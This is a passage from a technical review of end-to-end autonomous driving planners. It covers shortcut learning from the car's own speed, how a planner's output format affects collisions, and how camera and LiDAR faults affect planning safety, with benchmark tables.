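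The ranking changes when models are scored on collisions with the road boundary. Ego-MLP leaves the road almost twice as often as the best UniAD model, and a car that just drives straight leaves it far more often than either. So the cameras do help, but the benefit barely shows in path error or in collisions with other road users.

Another experiment shows that better perception of the road can even worsen a planner's scores on these two measures. Li and colleagues built a simple camera-based planner without ego status, then trained it to predict a map as well. Road-boundary collisions fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The map training cut collisions with other road users from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but raised them from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Since only about 13% of the test scenes are turns, the average rate of these collisions rose.

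### Blank images and false speeds

To find out what VAD's plans depend on, Li and colleagues took the version with ego status in both places and altered its inputs without retraining it. The detection score in the last column measures how well the model finds other road users, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the input | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-boundary collisions (%) | Detection score |
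|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Snow in images | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 |
| Fog in images | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 |
| Glare in images | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.63 | 41.7 |
| Rain in images | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
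| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 | 9.38 | 27.0 | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detects nothing, yet its path error grows by only 9 centimetres. Its plans are less safe, though, because collisions and road-boundary collisions both rise by half or more. For plans three seconds ahead, the collision rate rises from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test samples.

The results with false speeds are harder to interpret. Even a planner that uses its cameras properly needs the car's speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds, so a wrong speed should cause some error. A low road-boundary rate also does not always mean a good plan. With the speed set to zero, VAD plans to stay almost where it is, and a stationary car does not cross the edge of the road. The strongest evidence of a shortcut is that a false speed causes large errors while blanking the cameras causes a small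 one.

Li and colleagues also blanked the camera images for a version of VAD without ego status. Its path error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres, which shows that it had been using its cameras. Its overall road-boundary rate did not change, because the rate rose from about 9% to 18% on turns but fell on straight roads, where the model planned conservative, straight paths.

All these tests are open-loop, so the ego status at each new frame reflects a human driver's steering and braking. A model with blanked cameras can continue around a bend if it receives the turning rate of a car that is already turning, but the human driver had to see the bend to start the turn.

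The shortcut also depends on the data. The NAVSIM benchmark filters out scenes that a constant-speed prediction can solve, after which a network with only ego status no longer competes with models that use sensors (*Driving on Memory*, 2026). On Bench2Drive, where the routes are full of obstacles and merging traffic, AD-MLP does badly even in open-loop testing. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists its path error as 3.64 metres, against 0.91 for VAD. In closed loop, it has a driving score of 18 and completes no route successfully.

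### Separating the scene from the car's motion

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the architecture for mixing ego status into the bird's-eye view too early. Their model, AdaptiveAD, has two branches that share an image encoder. One branch builds its bird's-eye view without ego status, detects road users and lanes, and produces a planning query from the scene. The other includes ego status and is trained only to plan. A fusion module starts from a summary of the scene and uses attention to combine the two branches' queries into a path.

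*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps VAD's single chain of modules but is designed to remove misleading correlations between them. Suppose other cars brake in 80% of the training frames at junctions but in only 20% of frames overall, and the expert slows down 90% of the time when they brake and 10% of the time when they don't. The expert then slows down in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of frames at junctions, and a model may learn that junctions themselves are a reason to slow down.

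A method from causal inference called backdoor adjustment corrects for this. If S is the scene feature, Y the action and Z the context, then

P(Y | do(S)) = the sum over all z of P(Y | S, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

"do(S)" means setting the feature by intervention instead of observing it. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. CausalVAD only approximates this calculation. A trained VAD processes the training set once, and a clustering algorithm sorts its features for objects, map elements and road users' movements into 19 typical contexts. New modules then estimate how much of each feature the context explains and subtract some of it. None of the 19 contexts represents the car's own speed, so any effect on that shortcut is indirect.

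Both papers repeated the false-speed test on nuScenes. The table shows average path errors in metres, with each model listed below the version of VAD it was compared with.

| Model | True speed | Speed set to zero | Speed halved | Speed × 1.5 | 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 3.05 | 3.22 | 14.93 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 2.41 | 2.74 | 5.06 |
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 | 6.94 | 3.80 | 4.08 | 18.31 |
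| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 2.84 | 3.26 | 6.01 |

Both remedies reduce the reliance on speed but don't remove it. With the speed set to zero, the errors of AdaptiveAD and CausalVAD are still almost nine times their normal values, compared with a little over nine times for the two VAD baselines. The new models perform much better than the baselines when the speed is set to 100 metres per second, but a working car would hardly ever report that value.

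As expected, AdaptiveAD still responds to speed, because one of its branches receives it by design. The other, the scene branch, produces blurrier features for moving objects without ego status, so Tang and colleagues train it to imitate the features of the branch that has ego status. This may leak some speed information into the scene branch, though Tang and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that any leak is negligible. The split alone raised path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres but cut collisions from 0.22% to 0.15%. Later additions to the model reduced the path error.

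CausalVAD's results on turns are more encouraging, because the car's current motion is less useful for predicting its path there. CausalVAD's path error on turns was 0.69 metres, compared with 1.07 for VAD-tiny. The improvement was smaller on straight roads, where the errors were 0.55 and 0.75 metres.

In closed loop, AdaptiveAD's advantage is smaller. On Bench2Drive with the true speed, its driving score was 49.5 and VAD's was 44.4. Setting the speed to zero reduced the scores to 19.9 and 14.6, a loss of about 30 points for each model. With the speed multiplied by 1.5, AdaptiveAD lost 20 points and VAD lost 22. AdaptiveAD scored higher at every setting, but most of its lead was already present with the true speed. Halving the speed lowered each model's score by less than 4 points, even though it had multiplied their open-loop errors by about five. Tang and colleagues report a Bench2Drive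 score of 49.8 for CausalVAD and 42.7 for VAD-tiny, but only with the true speed. These scores show that CausalVAD drives better, but they don't establish that a weaker shortcut is the reason.

### Changing the history or the training

Another remedy is history dropout, which hides past frames at random during training so that the network cannot depend on them. In the 2021 CARLA experiments by Wen and colleagues, it raised the success rate from 33.0% to only 34.0%, well within the spread between training runs. Giving extra weight to the frames where the expert changes action worked better, raising the success rate to 43.4%. Wen and colleagues found those frames using the errors of a small network trained to predict each action from past actions alone. A model given only a single image and the speed did about as well, so the weighting removed the harm that history had done, but the model still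 gained little from history.

*AutoE2E* (2026) describes the same problem in a camera-based model that left the road in four of five simulated scenes within about 4 seconds of taking control. Its inputs included the car's recent turning rates, so a slight turn led to more turning. When the developers replayed the drives with that history set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even when the car had drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. They had not yet tested the change in closed loop, and list dropout, noise and a shorter history as things to try.

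Huang and colleagues' method, perception-guided self-supervision, uses the network's own perception as a source of training targets. The method moves the points of the expert's path onto the centre of the detected lane, trains the model to choose between the current lane and its neighbours, and penalises plans that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, the model achieved a driving score of 78.1 and a success rate of 48.6%, compared with 42.4 and 15.0% for VAD.

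Comparing the method with its own baseline is more informative, because the two networks are nearly the same. On merging and overtaking routes, the average success rate was 14.9% with ordinary imitation and 54.2% with the full method. A version trained without any imitation loss had a path error of 2.89 metres, more than three times the baseline's, yet it succeeded on 33.4% of these routes, so low open-loop error was a poor guide to driving ability here. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to less causal confusion, but they did not test the model with false speeds, and better lane targets could help for other reasons.

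Closed-loop scores can also hide the fact that a car is stuck. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive rates comfort in one-second segments, so every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. A model with a severe inertia problem could therefore get an excellent comfort score.

*DriveMLP* (2026) provides the clearest sign that architecture is only part of the cause. It tested a small planning network with and without ego status on the nuPlan benchmark. When the network learned by imitation, adding ego status lowered its score from 54.9 to 53.6, and a transformer trained the same way dropped from 61.3 to 54.8. When the small network learned by closed-loop reinforcement learning, adding ego status raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4.

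## How does the form of the planned output affect collisions?

The form of a planner's output can affect safety even when the sensors and route information stay the same. Suppose the expert in the training data sometimes stops at a junction and sometimes drives on, and the camera images do not explain the difference. A network that outputs a single plan can give only one speed. If it outputs several plans, it can cover both cases, but the system then needs a way to choose between them.

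| Output | How the car uses it | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and pedal commands | Carries them out directly | Averaging of different manoeuvres; poor transfer to other vehicles |
| One set of waypoints | A controller works out steering and speed from the positions | Speeds that hide uncertainty; no steering direction at a standstill |
| Path and separate target speed | A controller follows the path at that speed | A speed that does not suit the path |
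| Scores for a fixed list of trajectories | A controller follows the trajectory with the highest score | No suitable trajectory on the list, or a wrong score |
| Trajectories sampled by diffusion | A controller follows one sample, often after a selector has ranked several | A rare unsafe sample |

The oldest form of output is direct steering and pedal commands. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) explains that these transfer poorly between vehicles because vehicles respond differently to the same commands. Most recent models therefore plan a path and leave the commands to a controller built for the particular vehicle. But a controller that receives only the path also inherits the path's errors. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tries to reduce this problem with a learned controller that also receives scene features and the planner's internal features.

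### What a network learns from conflicting examples

Suppose the expert drives at 29 km/h in 60% of similar-looking situations and stops in the other 40%. If training penalises the squared error, the best single speed v is the one that minimises

0.6 × (29 − v)² + 0.4 × v².

The loss is lowest at the mean, 0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 0 = 17.4 km/h, a speed the expert never chose. A classifier that picks the most likely speed gives 29 km/h, which ignores the 40% chance that the car should stop.

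Averaging the recorded drivers' choices can be a sensible compromise for speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 17.4 km/h needs only 36% of the distance it needs at 29 km/h. But an average steering path can be worse than either choice. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left and half pass it 2 metres to the right, the average path goes straight into it. With a 60:40 split, the average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 metres to the left, which still hits a parked car. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) notes that a trained network may instead settle on one of the two manoeuvres. The car then avoids the obstacle, but the network no longer offers the other manoeuvre.

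TransFuser trains with the absolute error, which ideally gives the median instead of the mean. For speeds between 0 and 29 km/h, the expected error in the example is

0.6 × (29 − v) + 0.4 × v = 17.4 − 0.2v.

This keeps falling as v rises, so the best answer is 29 km/h. If stopping were the more common choice, the best answer would be 0 km/h. In theory, a network trained this way should never plan a speed between the two.

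In Jaeger and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the expert had four target speeds: 29 km/h for normal driving, 18 in intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 for stopping. TransFuser's plans, however, covered the whole range from 0 to 29. A likely reason is that a network's output usually changes gradually with its input. As the probability of stopping rises from 40% to 60%, the ideal output jumps from 29 to 0, but a smooth function has to pass through the speeds in between. The penalty for planning an in-between speed is also small. With a 60% chance that the right speed is 29 km/h and a 40% chance that it is 0, a plan of 17.4 km/h has an expected absolute error of 13.9, against 11.6 for a plan of 29. At 50:50, every speed from 0 to 29 has the same expected error. Some of the in-between speeds may just be ordinary acceleration, since a car that pulls away passes through all of them.

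### Waypoints compared with a path and a target speed

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether this averaging matters for safety. They started with their best TransFuser version so far, which had a transformer decoder and was trained with shifted images. They replaced its waypoints with a path, made of points at fixed distances instead of fixed times, and a probability for each of the four target speeds. The controller used either the most likely speed or the probability-weighted average of the four. In the 60:40 example, the weighted average is again 17.4 km/h, but the model now also outputs the probabilities behind it.

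| Output | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Static collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path and most likely speed | 40 ± 1 | 88 ± 2 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path and weighted speed | 50 ± 3 | 88 ± 1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The two path versions give the most informative comparison, because they differ only in how the controller uses the probabilities. Weighting the speeds cut vehicle collisions by a third and raised the driving score by 10 points, a gain well beyond the spread between training runs. The difference between waypoints and weighted speeds (0.70 against 0.83 collisions) is harder to judge, because the collision rates are reported without standard deviations.

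Both path versions hit fewer static objects. A path keeps its shape at any speed, but waypoints bunch together when the car is slow and coincide when it stops, so they give a poor steering direction or none.

In one scene, a cyclist might either cut in front of the car or give way. TransFuser's waypoints implied a speed between the two responses, and the lower speed let the car stop in time when the cyclist cut in. The model also slowed for a green light that might have turned red. This averaging helped, but it hid the reason for the speed. A plan of about 18 km/h could mean that the car is in an intersection, where the expert always slows down, or that there is a 40% chance that it should stop. With explicit probabilities, engineers could make the car stop whenever that chance exceeds, for example, 30%. Weighting speeds by their probabilities isn't always safe either. If the probability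 is 90% for stopping and 10% for driving on, the average is 2.9 km/h, and the car creeps towards whatever it should stop for.

The same effect may explain why TCP, the CARLA model whose plans also cut corners, had earlier avoided collisions better with waypoints than with direct commands. Waypoints sometimes did worse in large turns, so TCP's developers combined the two outputs. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the waypoints helped by slowing the car when the situation was uncertain, although their own experiment did not include direct commands.

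The experiment provides little evidence about swerving, because the lanes had no static obstacles and the expert changed lanes only at set places. All the driving was also below 35 km/h.

### Matching the speed to the path

When a model outputs the path and speed separately, the speed may not suit the path, as with TFv5 once it has left its route. *AlignDrive* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in models that predict both in parallel. One part of the decoder predicts the path, which sets the steering. Another predicts timed waypoints, which the controller uses only to set the speed. The vehicle might avoid another car if it followed the timed waypoints, but hit it when following the separately predicted path at the same speed.

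AlignDrive predicts the path first. It then uses attention to relate points along this path to the predicted positions of other road users at each time step. It outputs the distance to travel along the path in each interval, such as 4 metres, then 3, then 1. These distances cannot imply a different path from the one the car steers along.

Wu and colleagues also changed the training data. They added virtual road users to those the model had detected and shortened the expert's distances where these would lead to a collision. For example, if the expert covered 20 metres but only 12 were safe, they multiplied every step by 12/20 = 0.6. The table shows the results on Bench2Drive, where the collision rate is the share of routes that included a collision with a moving vehicle.

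| Speed output | Added road users | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints, in parallel with the path | No | 83.21 | 63.18 | 22.7 |
| Waypoints, based on the path | No | 84.85 | 65.45 | 19.5 |
| Distances along the path | No | 85.82 | 66.81 | 16.3 |
| Waypoints, based on the path | Yes | 86.54 | 68.92 | 15.7 |
| Distances along the path | Yes | 89.07 | 73.18 | 11.4 |

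Changing the architecture reduced the number of routes with a collision from about 50 to 36 out of 220, and adding road users reduced it to 25. The two changes also seem to reinforce each other, since adding road users raised the driving score by 3.25 points when the model planned with distances but only 1.69 when it planned with waypoints. Wu and colleagues argue that this is because waypoints mix steering with speed, while the added examples change only the speed. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

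The gains were also uneven across situations. AlignDrive succeeded on 75% of merging routes, compared with 50% for HiP-AD, an earlier model with parallel outputs. But AlignDrive did worse on emergency braking (75.0% against 83.3%) and overtaking (75.6% against 84.4%). The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the output's form.

Another option is to stop imitating the expert's speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a small module to existing models that predicts a path and then scores seven fixed speeds from 0 to 12 metres per second. One branch scores collision risk over a time horizon whose useful length depends on the rest of the network. Extending the horizon to 2 seconds lowered UniAD's driving score, while a longer horizon worked better for TFv6, which has LiDAR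 and a dense bird's-eye view.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A trajectory-scoring planner starts with a list of complete trajectories, usually typical examples taken from recorded driving. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the network assigns a probability to each trajectory and the car follows the most probable one. The planner cannot average a left and a right swerve, because each is a separate entry in the list.

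A planner that chooses from a list of trajectories can only drive the ones on the list. Suppose two neighbouring trajectories pass a parked van with 0.2 and 1.2 metres of clearance, and the second crosses into the path of an oncoming car. A clearance of 0.7 metres would be safe on both sides, but the planner cannot choose it. Better perception would not help, because the list does not include that trajectory.

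*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the list in Hydra-MDP to measure how much the list's size matters. It used the second version of NAVSIM's score, which adds checks for traffic lights and lane keeping, among others.

| Trajectories on the list | NAVSIM v2 score | Training memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.02 | 9.5 |
| 2,048 | 85.80 | 11.5 |
| 4,096 | 86.33 | 15.5 |
| 8,192 | 86.78 | 23.3 |
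| 16,384 | 87.35 | 38.9 |

Each doubling of the list added between 0.45 and 0.78 points, with no sign of levelling off before a list of 32,768 exceeded the graphics card's 48 GB of memory. In this range, the limit seems to come more from computing resources than from using a list.

SparseDriveV2 combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 trajectories. To avoid scoring them all, it first scores paths and profiles separately and keeps the best 20 of each. It then scores the 400 resulting combinations, because a sharp turn and a high speed may each look reasonable alone but be unsafe together. Letting these combinations draw on the scene features again raised the score from 87.7 to 89.9 with standard attention, but by only 0.2 points with a method that samples features along the path. The early filtering could discard a path that is safe only at a particular speed.

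### Sampling plans by diffusion

A diffusion planner generates its trajectories instead of picking them from a list. In training, the software mixes a recorded plan with random noise:

noisy plan = √a × recorded plan + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy plan and the scene. On the road, it starts with random numbers and removes the predicted noise over several steps. Different starting numbers can lead to different manoeuvres. The training loss is a squared error here too, but a half-cleaned plan already leans left or right, so the later steps can complete one swerve instead of averaging both.

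Machado and Antonelo compared diffusion with squared-error regression using the same image encoder design. Their models received a top-down view of CARLA's roads and produced steering and throttle commands. When the route was visible, the regression models lasted for 83% of the allowed time on average, while the diffusion models finished every drive without an infraction. When the route was hidden and the car had to choose its own way through intersections, regression did better. At the best checkpoint in the training town, it averaged 125 distance units, while plain diffusion averaged 52, with individual diffusion drives ranging from 1 to 121. Adding a regression loss to the diffusion model during training raised its average to 305. This model still generated its output by diffusion sampling, so much of the unreliability came from training. The tests had no moving traffic, and the hidden-route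 tests used only two training runs per method.

Plain diffusion can also lose the variety that makes it attractive. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion version of TransFuser produced 20 almost identical plans. DiffusionDrive, an earlier planner, prevents this by starting from typical trajectories, called anchors, with noise added. Its plans are varied, but many are bad. On NAVSIM, the best of its 20 plans scored 93.5 on average, while the ten best averaged only 75.3.

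The cause is mostly the training. Each recording contains one human path, so training corrects only the plan whose anchor is closest to it. The other plans receive a low probability but no correction to their shape, even if they run into another car. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning that penalises every colliding plan. It compares plans that don't collide only with others from the same anchor, so a good left turn is not judged against going straight. This raised the average score of the ten best plans to 84.4.

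Safety still depends on the selector. The plan DiffusionDrive picks scores 88.1 on average, over 5 points below the best plan it generates. In *FIRE-Drive*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that two plans can look nearly the same even though one passes much closer to a vehicle, and that no selector can recover a safe manoeuvre missing from the set. Their model restricts the early part of each starting trajectory to drivable places within the car's reach, though the later steps can still move the plan elsewhere.

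*GWMDriveVLA* reports that in 1.18% of test scenes, the best and worst of six sampled plans stayed within 1 metre of each other, yet their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. Sural and Rajkumar found that DiffusionDrive's final plan scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes (5.4%) and left the drivable area in 448 of those.

Sampling a plan adds a risk that choosing the most likely class does not. If one sampled plan in a thousand is unsafe and the car makes ten plans per second, it will make about six unsafe plans in a ten-minute drive. Most would do little harm if a good plan replaced them a tenth of a second later, but one could cause a collision when another vehicle is very close.

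### Comparing outputs with the same encoder

*GWMDriveVLA* also provides the clearest comparison of output forms. It froze the features of a vision-language model and trained different planning decoders on them by imitation, three times each. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, learns a direction of movement from noise to a plan.

| Planning decoder | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | 86.8 |
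| Flow matching | 86.5 |
| Direct regression of one plan | 80.9 |
| Choice from a discrete vocabulary | 73.4 |

The decoders are about the same size, with 32 to 36 million parameters, so capacity probably doesn't explain the gaps. Blurring the images widened the gaps by another 7.7 points for regression and 23.3 for the vocabulary. Diffusion took 80 milliseconds per plan with five denoising steps, while the two weaker decoders took less than 1. Using three steps cut diffusion's time to 45 milliseconds with no measurable loss. The training recipe came from an existing diffusion planner, so it may have suited diffusion best.

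Scoring planners can perform well despite the poor result for the vocabulary. SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 91.2 for DiffusionDriveV2 and 91.5 for FIRE-Drive, and all three use the same type of image encoder. Besides imitating the human path, SparseDriveV2 learns from a rule-based program that rates its candidates for safety and progress. Training with those ratings produces a very different planner from training only to imitate, so the training target seems to matter at least as much as the vocabulary.

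These scores are also a weaker measure of collision avoidance than they appear. On NAVSIM's separate measure of avoiding at-fault collisions, SparseDriveV2 scores 98.5, DiffusionDriveV2 98.3 and the original TransFuser 97.7. The models differ much more in progress along the route, where SparseDriveV2 scores 88.6 and TransFuser 79.2. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found that, across eight models, the collision measure had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with Bench2Drive's driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress.

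SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive perform almost equally in closed loop on Bench2Drive, with driving scores of 89.15 and 89.07 and success rates of 70.0% and 73.2%. SparseDriveV2 picks from more than 260,000 trajectories and AlignDrive predicts distances along a path, but both check the speed against the path before the car moves. FIRE-Drive, which uses diffusion, was close to SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM but has a driving score of 71.4 on Bench2Drive.

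## What happens when a camera or LiDAR fails?

The planning decoder computes every type of plan from features that depend on the sensor data. A camera can lose power, blur, collect dirt or point into the sun. A LiDAR can lose returns, the laser reflections it uses to measure distance. The table shows how six faults affect a camera-only network and a fusion network, which combines cameras with LiDAR.

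| Fault | Camera-only network | Fusion network |
|---|---|---|
| Camera blackout | No information from that camera | LiDAR still measures shapes and distances, but not the colour of a traffic light |
| Motion blur | Edges weaken, so objects are harder to find and place | LiDAR distances may stay accurate |
| Dirt on the lens | One region of the image disappears | LiDAR points still cover the hidden region |
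| Glare | A bright spot hides one region, and haze lowers the contrast around it | LiDAR points still cover the hidden region |
| Lost LiDAR returns | No effect | Cameras still show the objects, but their distances are less certain |
| Wrong position or heading | The route target point moves, and stored features no longer line up with new ones | The same errors occur |

The network keeps planning when a camera blacks out. The image encoder turns the black image into features, and the later modules process them as usual. If nothing in the features resembles a vehicle, the detection module outputs an empty list, as it would on an empty road. UniAD's final optimiser can't move waypoints away from occupied cells if the network predicts none.

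### UniAD and ST-P3 under 24 conditions

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, Delcore (2026) tested two camera-based models, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions that covered weather, lighting, sensor failures and image distortions. When the cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that did not exist.

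Delcore points out that these failures call for different safety measures. An alarm that goes off when the number of detected objects suddenly drops to zero might catch UniAD's failure but not ST-P3's. A planner that relies on an empty list may drive into something, while one that relies on false detections may brake or swerve for no reason. The two models differ in many parts, so the comparison does not show which part causes the difference.

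Delcore measured the danger with Total Risk, a severity score that combines how soon an incident would happen, how close the car comes to it and how hard the impact would be. A plain collision rate, by contrast, counts a slow bump and a fast crash equally.

Delcore then trained a separate machine-learning model to predict how much Total Risk would differ from its value in good conditions. Its inputs described how the driving model's auxiliary outputs, which are intermediate results such as detections, vary over space and time. Outputs from the early stages of the driving network were the most informative. The predictor can run while the car drives and trigger a precaution when the expected risk rises.

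Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked reliably on milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly on severe ones, probably because they had to extrapolate. Suppose light fog reduces the number of detected cars from ten to nine, and a broken camera reduces it to zero. A predictor trained on examples with zero and ten detections can estimate the risk at nine by interpolating, but one trained only on examples with nine and ten has to extrapolate far beyond its data to estimate the risk at zero.

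A predictor of this kind also depends on the perception it is meant to check. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a risk monitor that uses UniAD's internal features. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, so the features contained no information about it and the monitor did not predict the collision. In another, UniAD detected a road user coming from the side but still planned to go straight, and the monitor predicted the collision.

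### Low path error and high collision rates

In open-loop tests, a sensor fault can multiply the collision rate while barely changing the average path error. Suppose the human driver stops 1 metre behind a parked car, but a planner that misses the car stops 1.5 metres further on. If this happens in 1% of scenes, it adds at most 1.5 centimetres to the average path error but one percentage point to the collision rate.

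In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in UniAD and VAD. They applied simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severity levels, to 250 nuScenes scenarios. They also tested their own planner, RoboDriveVLM, and reimplementations of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, all built on the same pretrained vision-language model. The table shows results for two of the six conditions, averaged over the severity levels.

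| Model | Path error, clean (m) | Path error, dark (m) | Path error, blur (m) | Collisions, clean (%) | Collisions, dark (%) | Collisions, blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
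| RoboDriveVLM with LiDAR and radar | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

In darkness, VAD's path error rose by only 5 centimetres, but its collision rate doubled. Excess brightness raised UniAD's path error by 24%, to 0.82 metres, and quadrupled its collision rate, to 0.52%.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based models are more robust, partly because they compare each model's collision rate with its own rate on clean data. By that measure, motion blur multiplied UniAD's collisions by nine and slightly reduced OpenEMMA's. But UniAD's clean rate of 0.13% is only about seven of the 5,689 test frames, so a few extra collisions change the ratio a lot. OpenEMMA's collision rate is already high on clean data, which is why, according to Liao and colleagues, it hardly rises. In rain, UniAD and OpenEMMA planned collisions about equally often, at 0.59% and 0.57%.

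OpenEMMA's path error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six conditions, which could also mean that it makes little use of its camera. It receives one front image and five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, and a planner that mostly extrapolates from past motion would have similarly steady errors. VAD likewise kept planning with blank cameras. Liao and colleagues did not test OpenEMMA with blank images, which would help to show how much it relies on its camera.

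A planner that relies on its cameras should get much worse without them. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that blank images raised the path error of BridgeAD, another nuScenes planner, from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front view left, the figures were 0.68 metres and 0.22%.

### Hiding the hazard or hiding something else

Dirt and low sun usually damage only part of an image, so their effect may depend on what they cover. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tested this on three vision-language-action models (AutoVLA, Impromptu-VLA and Qwen-Drive), using 691 nuScenes scenes with a road user on or near the path that the human drove. Guo and Song added dirt or glare either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. The damage was equally severe in both positions but hid the road user only in the first.

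When dirt in the image covered the hazard, the share of AutoVLA's plans that led to a collision rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. When the same dirt was elsewhere in the image, the share was 16.9%, and the difference from the clean image was small enough to be chance. In 92% of the scenes where only the dirty image led to a collision, AutoVLA planned to drive further than it did with the clean image. Impromptu-VLA also planned to drive slightly further when the hazard was hidden.

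Qwen-Drive responded more cautiously when dirt covered the hazard. Its plans became 1.1 metres shorter, and its collision rate did not change significantly. But in real night recordings, its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher with dirt over the hazard than with dirt elsewhere, even though its plans were again shorter.

Fog, which lowers the contrast of the whole image, raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 percentage points. Moderate glare away from the hazard raised it by 2.8 points, possibly because the simulated glare spreads a haze over the whole image. However, in 599 other scenes from day, rain and night recordings, the collision rate was 5.2% both with and without fog.

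These results are open-loop, and AutoVLA had a high collision rate even on clean images. In nearly all of those clean-image collisions, the plan went further than the human driver did, often into a stationary car that the human had stopped behind. The first contact came after a median of 4.5 seconds, by which time a real car would have replanned many times. Within the first 3 seconds, the collision rate was 0.6% on clean images and just 1.0% with dirt over the hazard, a difference that could be chance. If the dirt stayed on the lens, the model would also make its later plans without seeing the hazard, but an open-loop test can't show what would happen then.

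### Past frames as a bridge

Models that use past frames can tolerate a short fault. AutoVLA receives four frames from each of three cameras, taken half a second apart. When Guo and Song added severe glare to all four, the collision rate was 20.9%. With glare on only the newest frame, it was 16.6%, close to the clean result. The older frames still showed the hazard, although the plans were almost 0.9 metres longer than with clean images. If the glare persists, it reaches all four frames after 1.5 seconds and the benefit disappears.

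Guo and Song's repair software lets the model use earlier clean images for longer. It compares each new frame with the last clean one to find regions that have become overexposed or lost their texture. It fills a small damaged region from the clean frame, and replaces the whole image if more than a quarter of it is damaged. When dirt covered the hazard, the software lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% without any change to the network.

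The test scenes suit this repair because the car's median speed was only 1.9 metres per second and more than a third of the cars were standing still. The replacement image was 2 seconds old, so the car had typically moved less than 4 metres since the image was taken. At 15 metres per second, it would have moved 30 metres, and the old image could be badly out of date.

Correcting the old image for the car's movement did not help in the tests. When the software filled only the damaged region, the correction raised the collision rate from 17.5% to 18.2% under dirt and from 17.0% to 19.0% under glare, probably because it stretched nearby objects. Fog is also a problem because the previous frame is just as foggy as the current one. When most of the image has lost contrast, a later version of the repair applies a haze-removal filter instead.

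Some models, including UniAD, store features instead of images. They shift the previous bird's-eye-view grid according to the car's measured motion and combine it with the new one. An object hidden for a moment can therefore remain in the features, but so can a false detection. An error in the measured motion puts old features in the wrong place. If the measured change in heading is off by 2 degrees, the stored grid places a car 30 metres ahead about 1 metre too far to one side, which may put it in the wrong part of the lane.

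### Where camera and LiDAR data meet

A LiDAR gives the network a second source of information about what the camera has lost. How much it helps depends partly on where the network combines the two. Engineers have several options:

- They can attach image information to individual laser points before the main encoders. A damaged image then affects the points from the start.
- They can let two encoders exchange features, as TransFuser does at several stages.
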